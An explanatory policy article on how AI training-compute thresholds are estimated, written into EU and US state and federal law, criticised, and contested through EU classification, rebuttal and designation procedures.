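# How disputes over AI compute thresholds and model rules are contested and settled through institutions

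## Compute thresholds, the laws that use them, and four kinds of dispute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or to the company that developed it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train the model. The European Union put its main threshold at 10^25 operations in the AI Act, its general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. California and New York put theirs at 10^26, ten times as high. Most AI models fall far below either figure, so the strict duties fall almost entirely on the developers of the most advanced models.

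Firms, governments and campaigners contest compute thresholds because they help determine developers' legal duties. In California, a large developer above the threshold must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of risk assessments, while a developer below it has none of these duties. The disputes take place in regulators' offices, rulemaking procedures, legislatures and courts, and are of four kinds: how much compute a model used, what counts as compute under the law, where the threshold should be, and who had the right to set it.

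### Training compute and how to estimate it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little while the model processes text that the developer has split into fragments, called tokens. The arithmetic this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than the total number of operations.

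Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods of estimation, one that starts from the model's parameters and one that starts from the hardware. For the usual kind of language model the parameter-based method comes down to a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more.

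Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count, which adds up the operations in each part of the network, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in a passage. The short formula leaves out this computation, which grows with the length of the passage.

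N counts only active parameters, which can change the estimate by far more than 7 percent. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on active parameters, well under the EU threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

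The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that maximum they achieved. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta chose. Meta also reported that its chips reached 38 to 43 percent of that peak, which gives a total of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running at 40 percent of their peak would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations and nearly ten months to perform 10^26.

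The choice of method makes no legal difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because every estimate is about four times the EU threshold and less than half the US one. For a model close to a threshold, the choice could determine whether the model counts as above it. Erben and colleagues treat agreement between the two methods as one way for a regulator to check what a developer has declared.

Both methods leave open which computation belongs in the total. A developer may train a model on general text, train it further on worked problems, and then use an older model to write new training material for it. Erben and colleagues advise counting everything that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with a defined set of exclusions. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, includes in the total the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training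 on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification.

### What the number does in law

In California, crossing the threshold triggers duties directly, even if the developer can prove that its model is mediocre and harmless. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broad, adaptable AI model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

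The EU threshold works through a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that follows from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. The AI Act's stricter duties apply to systemic-risk models. These are general-purpose AI models (models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks) with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51, which the compliance firm Holistic AI reprints in *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider (the company that places the model on the market) may argue that its model lacks them despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, either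 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. SB 53 includes no similar power to designate models.

A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, has an even weaker status. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use it as an indication that a model may count as general-purpose. The Act does not contain this figure, so it reflects how the Commission reads the law and intends to apply it.

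### Why lawmakers choose a number

Instead of setting numerical thresholds, lawmakers could have required special care from anyone who develops a dangerously capable model. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow, is still the usual account of that choice. It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a judge or official applying a standard decides afterwards whether a driver's speed was excessive. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to collect the relevant knowledge in advance. Standards cost more to follow and apply because people must guess or pay for advice, and every case needs a fresh judgment. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better where the same situation comes up often, since the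 cost of writing the rule is spread over many cases.

Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds that pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An agency could in principle judge that few models one at a time, so a threshold seems an odd choice if the number of models is the only consideration.

Timing is a better explanation. A developer commits very large sums to a training run before anyone can test the finished model, so if its duties depended on a test of capabilities, it would learn them only after spending the money. The developer can estimate compute beforehand because it has to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues point out that a company renting out the chips might also be able to confirm the amount without seeing anything proprietary. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same kinds of advantages when it reviews the law's definitions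 each year: whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it.

Lawmakers who use a threshold give up accuracy in individual cases, because it will catch some large but unremarkable models and miss some small but capable ones. Kaplow would attribute these errors to the threshold's simplicity, since rules can also be complex. A rule with several measures would make fewer errors but take more work to draft and check. A fixed number also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. People disagree about how serious these errors are for compute thresholds, but the lawmakers knew about them. In the opening findings of SB 53, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may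 be needed at that time". The expert group convened by California's governor took much the same view. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised policymakers to provide for changing the values and, where needed, replacing the measure itself.

The EU's presumption is an attempt to combine a general test with a numerical threshold. The legal test is still whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but the threshold means the Commission does not have to apply that test from scratch to every large model. The drawback is that a company above the threshold can dispute the presumption.

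### The thresholds in late 2026

The American state laws closely resemble one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus built on published safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an early federal draft from June 2026 also closely tracked the three state laws.

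The state laws differ in whom they cover and what they require. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the New York law covers only companies that meet both the compute and the revenue test, in practice a handful such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whereas California puts some duties on frontier developers of any size. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois has added annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

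No federal threshold is in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that both the order and the EU regime count only training compute and leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions. The main candidate to fill the federal gap is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It has been before two House committees since 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

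| Regime | Threshold (operations) | Other triggers | Status | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI model | 10^23 (indicative) | Model can generate language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines since July 2025 | Commission, by revising the guidelines |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk model | 10^25 (rebuttable presumption) | Commission decision based on capabilities or impact | Duties apply since August 2025 | Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects |
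| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In effect since January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue, for large developers | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 | Legislature |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | Bill in committee, under revision | Congress; an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise it |
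| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Very large computing clusters | No longer in force since January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce, while it was in force |

The triggers other than compute can determine which duties apply to a company. A company with $60 million in revenue, $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. It would escape the fuller duties in California because SB 53's only trigger besides compute is revenue.

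A legislature can also set a threshold that doesn't count operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would cover systems whose training costs more than $100 million at American cloud prices, with a separate revenue test for the operator. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the bill would cover only larger training runs, even if no official decided to change the threshold.

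A threshold set in operations stays fixed until someone with the authority changes it, so the last column of the table is important. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Under Secretary to consider the same two developments, but would allow only increases. If better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute, the natural response would be to lower the threshold, but under the bill as introduced only Congress could do that.

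### Four kinds of dispute

An application dispute is about whether a given model or company falls under a rule. Suppose a European developer uses the 6ND formula to estimate a model's training compute at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, while the Commission uses hardware records and gets 1.03 × 10^25. Both accept the rule and agree on what it means, but they disagree about whether this model crosses the threshold. Better records or an agreed method of measurement would settle the dispute.

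An interpretation dispute is about what the words of a rule mean. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and Erben and colleagues found that the phrase needs clarifying. If an older model generated part of a new model's training text, the phrase alone does not make clear whether the compute used to generate that text counts toward the new model's total. The answer will affect every provider that trains in this way, including those that have never dealt with the regulator.

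A parameter dispute is about a value inside the rule, such as whether the EU's threshold of 10^25 should rise to 10^26. The presumption now covers Llama 3.1 405B but would not at the higher value. People on both sides of such a dispute can agree that compute is a sensible measure and that the Commission is the right body to set the figure.

A framework dispute is about who may set the rule, by what procedure, or on what basis the law regulates models. The clearest current case is the relation between federal and state thresholds in the United States. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the fields it covers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets. All three use the same 10^26 threshold as the bill, so the dispute is hardly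 about the number. In November 2026 Trahan released a revised outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Demands to replace compute with another measure are also framework disputes, since they concern the basis of the rule.

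The four kinds of dispute can overlap. Suppose a provider uses 60 percent of a model's compute on the first training run and 40 percent on later reinforcement learning. If the Commission read the Act as excluding reinforcement learning from the total, the provider could use about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in all before the presumption applied. This would formally be a question of interpretation, but for that provider it would have the same effect as raising the threshold by two thirds.

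A single dispute can also move through several of these kinds. The developer with the disputed figure of 1.03 × 10^25 may begin by contesting the measurement. If it loses, it can argue that some of the compute should not count, then that the 10^25 threshold is too low for present-day models, and finally that compute is the wrong basis for regulation. The facts, the parties and the developer's aim of escaping the stricter duties stay the same, but each new argument would require a larger change in the law, and the official who can grant one may have no power to grant the next. The Commission can accept a corrected measurement in an individual case and can explain in guidelines what it counts as training. To change the threshold, it has to adopt a delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. To abolish the category of systemic-risk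 models, the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act.

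## Why training compute is disputed as a trigger

The debate over whether compute is the right basis for regulating AI is older than most of the laws. It gained prominence in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. He asked whether a threshold should rest on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks, as the AI publication Transformer reported in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024). The two sides disagree about whether compute identifies the right models for closer inspection and how long it will continue to do so, though hardly anyone on either side believes that it measures risk.

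### The case for compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of training compute as a trigger is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), which is separate from the similarly titled study for the European Commission. Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, which is roughly its error in predicting text. More compute lowers loss, and lower loss tends to bring greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, or if it fails while many people depend on it. They concede that each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

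Supporters of compute thresholds prefer compute largely because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders could verify it. An early estimate lets the law require strong cybersecurity during the training run. Runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a price they call optimistic, so a startup or a university department would rarely come near either threshold.

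The protection a compute threshold gives small firms weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after about seven years.

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment. A developer above the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it had to keep. The EU's rebuttable presumption leaves room for this second stage. California's SB 53 gives developers no such chance to rebut, but most of its duties are to publish and report, which Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold can justify.

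### Efficiency and the GPT-5 problem

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, had attacked the idea a few months earlier in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that American law can regulate banks more strictly as they get larger, and this works tolerably well, because banks want to grow. Compute is a cost, so developers try to get the same result with less of it whether or not a law gives them another reason. Ball pointed to a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after its release with, by his figures, about one eighteenth of the parameters.

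Ball concluded that regulators would have two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the largest models, they would cover only a few big companies, which already test their models, and smaller developers would reach the same capabilities unobserved. If they left the threshold alone, falling compute prices would eventually bring much of the industry under the rules.

Heim and Koessler distinguish efficiency from evasion. With the methods available at a given time, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold also gets a weaker model. This is a good answer to the fear that firms will game the threshold, but the threshold can still go out of date as methods become more efficient, and they accept that regulators will have to update it.

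Transformer instead argued that a threshold only has to catch a dangerous capability the first time it appears. It proposed setting the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below the amount expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests found nothing. The article deliberately left aside what to do once smaller models catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. If so, a threshold used this way would give regulators at most a year's warning.

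The warning also depends on the best models being the largest, and GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another increase of that size would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A threshold set just below the compute people expected GPT-5 to use could easily have missed the actual model.

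Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training, the training that follows a model's first long run on general text (pre-training). Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason through a problem made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

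At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the first budget would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 operations and the second about 3.1 × 10^25. Two equally good models trained on these budgets would fall on opposite sides of California's threshold, though both would exceed the EU's. The prices are too rough to place GPT-5 relative to the thresholds, but they suggest that the higher American threshold is more likely to separate equally good models. Heim and Koessler had described the EU figure as aimed at models on the 2024 frontier and the US figure at models beyond it.

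Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would again require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

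### Capability from sources the threshold misses

Laws can account for growth in post-training by counting its compute toward the total. SB 53 already does this, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU Act supports it. An international agreement could also limit post-training separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for such agreements, lists one that would prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations and total training above 10^24. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning large models usually added about 1 percent more compute and at most about 14 percent. Their advice makes less sense once post-training is a large share of training compute.

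Inference, the computation a model performs when it answers a question, is harder to include in the total. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it had more time to work on them, and other leading developers soon copied the approach. A developer can't know before training how much inference its customers will buy, and the amount a model uses can vary greatly from one question to the next. Adding inference would therefore remove the main practical advantage of compute, which is that a developer can estimate it in advance.

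Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability at much lower cost. The EU recital mentions the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model. If one company owns both models, the regulator may already know the company through the larger one, but if a different company distils a published model, the regulator may get no warning from the threshold.

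Estimates of how much training compute these methods can replace vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Equivalent saving in training compute | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Studies from 2023, cited by Heim and Koessler | 5 to 20 times | Improvements made after pre-training |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 10 times | Reasoning methods in post-training; a rough figure that varies by benchmark |
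| Ansari, 2026 | 100 times | An example of what extra inference might replace |
| An OpenAI researcher's claim, October 2024 | 100,000 times | The reasoning approach as a whole |

The size of the saving can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold. If a capability once required 10^26 operations, a fivefold saving would reduce that to 2 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold, while a hundredfold saving would reduce it to 10^24, far below it. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower as a safety margin against future post-training methods. A tenfold margin would cover the saving Epoch AI estimated but not the one in Ansari's example. Heim and Koessler also expected that better post-training would not let models skip several generations of growth in compute, and the case for the threshold as a lasting filter depends heavily on that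 forecast.

Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful pre-screen, but wants separate rules for inference. He rated the feasibility of twenty ways to monitor models in use, verify what companies report about them or enforce limits. Fifteen rely on technology that large commercial providers already operate, but he assumed a cooperative company and a user with modest skills. None of the twenty was adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade the rules, and the ratings do not cover models that people run on their own machines. The ratings are also mostly one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

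*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considers what would happen if pre-training stopped producing better models. Its "pretraining frontier" is the highest level of capability that developers can reach by enlarging pre-training alone. A shortage of text could be one reason progress stops there. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, compared with roughly 15 trillion used for a leading model, and there were already reports that companies were running into trouble. If the leading companies stalled at this frontier, chips would become cheaper and other companies would catch up. Regulators would then have many more developers to watch and no simple way to tell which would make the next advance.

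Caputo also described a different outcome, in which inference and automated research favor the companies with the most chips and the industry stays concentrated. Epoch AI's forecast of renewed growth in training compute fits that outcome better. Even then, a regulator could use compute to identify which companies to watch, but not necessarily which of their models mattered.

### Can anyone check the number?

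Compute thresholds are also harder to enforce when developers divide a training run among several data centres, as Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers were learning to do this, partly because no single site could supply enough electricity. The legal total stays the same, but each site's operator sees only part of it. SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A developer could have avoided this check by dividing its run among three or four facilities.

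Transformer considered the worry misplaced, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be unlikely to lie about it with a good chance of being caught. Ball largely agreed about the leading American companies, but his worry was about other actors. He also acknowledged that nobody knew whether training could be spread across data centres with different owners or different types of chip.

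*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it examined all relied on figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical means of verifying them. Decentralised training would make a verification system harder to build. Outsiders may eventually be able to verify compute, but for now the threshold depends on honest reporting by a small number of well-known companies.

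### The alternatives and who would run them

Critics have proposed three main replacements for training compute: tests of what a model can do, the number of people who use it, and the size of the company that makes it. Each would have a different institution decide who falls under the law.

| Trigger | When it can be measured | Cost to small firms | Ways to avoid it | Institution it would favour |
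|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, by estimate | Low at first, rising as chips get cheaper | Efficient methods, distillation, more inference | The body that sets the number, and cloud companies that could confirm it |
| Capability tests | During or after training | High if every model needs testing | Weak performance on purpose, or a favourable choice of tests | Technical bodies that design and run tests |
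| Number of users | After release | Low, except for a small firm with a popular product | Keeping a model for internal use | Regulators of online platforms |
| Company revenue or R&D spending | Before training, from accounts and budgets | Low if the figure is high | Dividing a business among several companies | Supervisors and auditors of companies |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to control, but they are expensive and unreliable. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Transformer argued that testing every new model would ruin many startups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that plainly pose no danger. A regulator would therefore still need a cheaper measure to decide which models to test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan,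 2025) adds that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent for a trigger based on user numbers. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The figure is fairly easy to count and hard to manipulate, but it can't trigger duties in time to address dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model.

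Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or planned to do so in the current one. They argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A law covering the company would apply to both, and officials would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

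GPT-5 is a good example for those who favour a spending trigger. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its flagship model probably shrank. A spending trigger would have captured OpenAI's growing effort, which the training compute of its main model did not reflect.

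A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such manoeuvres would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous models from companies below the threshold become common. Their definition would also cause disputes, because it covers research that aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, and a company with a large and varied research budget would have good reason to argue about which projects qualify. Several American laws have since added revenue tests to their compute thresholds. This compromise reduces the burden on small firms, but it still misses a low-compute model from a rich company that has no model above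 the compute threshold.

Proposals for different triggers would favour different institutions. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that compute-based definitions could align AI rules with the regulation of computing hardware. That would suit officials who already oversee chips and data centres. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. That would give a technical agency and the firms it consults much of the power to decide which developers the law covers.

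Regulating companies would favour bodies like those that oversee finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors who would examine a developer's security and decision-making as well as its models, and a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An article in Lawfare describes an idea under consideration in the US executive branch, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A developer could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, and the article proposes designing its governance carefully to address this.

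A dispute over which trigger to use is a framework dispute, even when the arguments are technical. Neither the European Commission nor California's Department of Technology can regulate companies by their research budgets instead of training compute, so a critic who is right about inference or distillation would still have to persuade a legislature.

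## Contesting the classification of a single model in the EU

A provider can seek to free its own model from the EU's stricter duties without persuading a legislature. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, it can argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the compute threshold. The same article lets the Commission apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold. Each decision settles how the rules apply to one model, and the provider can challenge it in the EU courts.

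### Notification and rebuttal

Under the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must start the process by notifying the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for providers to estimate training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life, because later training could take the total over the threshold.

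In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated the number. The provider may attach arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the burden of proof is on the provider.

A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Its evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and methods, and the tools it is likely to use. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It has no fixed cutoff for capability because it expects the level that counts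 as high-impact to change as models improve.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious such argument, that the provider's safeguards adequately mitigate the risk. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of complying with the stricter duties. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

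Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. The final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the stricter duties continue to apply while the provider waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be seriously wrong, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

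### A model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company settles this plan on 1 March, it has to notify the Commission by 15 March, before it has a model to test. Its evidence will be a forecast based on smaller models it has trained on similar data. Suppose the forecast is 55 percent on a set of difficult reasoning and programming tasks, where the leading models score about 90 percent.

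The company has a good case because its model is 35 points behind the leaders and so does not appear to have high-impact capabilities. The model's compute is also only 20 percent above the threshold, which helps the case.

The Commission could still doubt a forecast based on pre-training, because it may underestimate what the provider will gain from later reinforcement learning. The model might also be mediocre overall but match the most advanced models in one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. The Act leaves open whether one such skill would be enough to justify the classification. A careful provider would therefore submit results for many kinds of task and explain its planned post-training.

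Training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 83 percent of the planned computation. On the most natural reading of the guidelines, the stricter duties would begin then, even if the Commission had not replied. The company would have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the Commission accepted the company's arguments three months later, these duties would end that day, but the company would already have paid for three months of compliance.

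Article 52 expects a provider to present its arguments with the notification, but actual benchmark results, which would be better evidence than a forecast, become available only after training. The right to request reassessment covers models that the Commission has designated using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Article provides no equivalent right if a model crossed the threshold and its provider failed to rebut the presumption. After a rejection, the provider could still submit the new results, but Article 52 would not expressly require the Commission to consider them.

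### Designation below the threshold

To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data and compute, benchmark results and the number of users. Under the Annex, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market. The Commission adds in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A small model distilled from a much larger one could therefore come under the stricter duties even if it falls below the compute threshold.

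The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by issuing a "qualified alert". Article 90 lets it do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. It had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

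An alert allows the Commission to request documents or evaluate the model, after informing the board of member-state representatives that advises on the Act, but it does not change the provider's duties. The Commission may then decide not to designate the model. The only alerts that Article 52 links to designation under Annex XIII are those about a concrete risk. An alert that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 would probably be more useful against a provider that had failed to notify the Commission.

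The Commission can also designate a model whose provider was required to notify the Commission and did not. If the model is above the threshold, the Commission can rely on the presumption, so it mainly has to establish how much compute was used. The stricter duties apply from when the model met the condition, so the provider may already have broken them. The Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

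A provider whose model has been designated under Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so the provider cannot repeat an argument that has already failed. One such reason might be that newer models have overtaken the designated one. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the designation. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

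| Step | Who has to show what | Stricter duties in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider: the estimated compute and how it calculated the figure | Apply once the model meets the condition |
| Rebuttal | Provider: that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | Continue until the Commission accepts the arguments |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission: that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact | Begin when the Commission informs the provider |
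| Designation after a failure to notify | Commission: that the model met the condition | Apply from the date it met the condition |
| Reassessment | Provider: new reasons that have arisen since designation | Continue unless the Commission withdraws the designation |

Article 52 gives rival companies and campaigners no right to demand that the Commission designate a model. They can send the Commission information, and it has opened a complaints tool and a separate tool for whistleblowers.

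### The public record so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list, designation or decision on a rebuttal appears to have become public by late 2026. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which models the Commission treats as systemic-risk or whether it has released one from the stricter duties.

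One reason for the silence may be that the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that technical discussions with providers are the first choice of the AI Office, the department responsible for these models. It also says most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that has already arranged to meet the stricter duties has less to gain from arguing that they do not apply.

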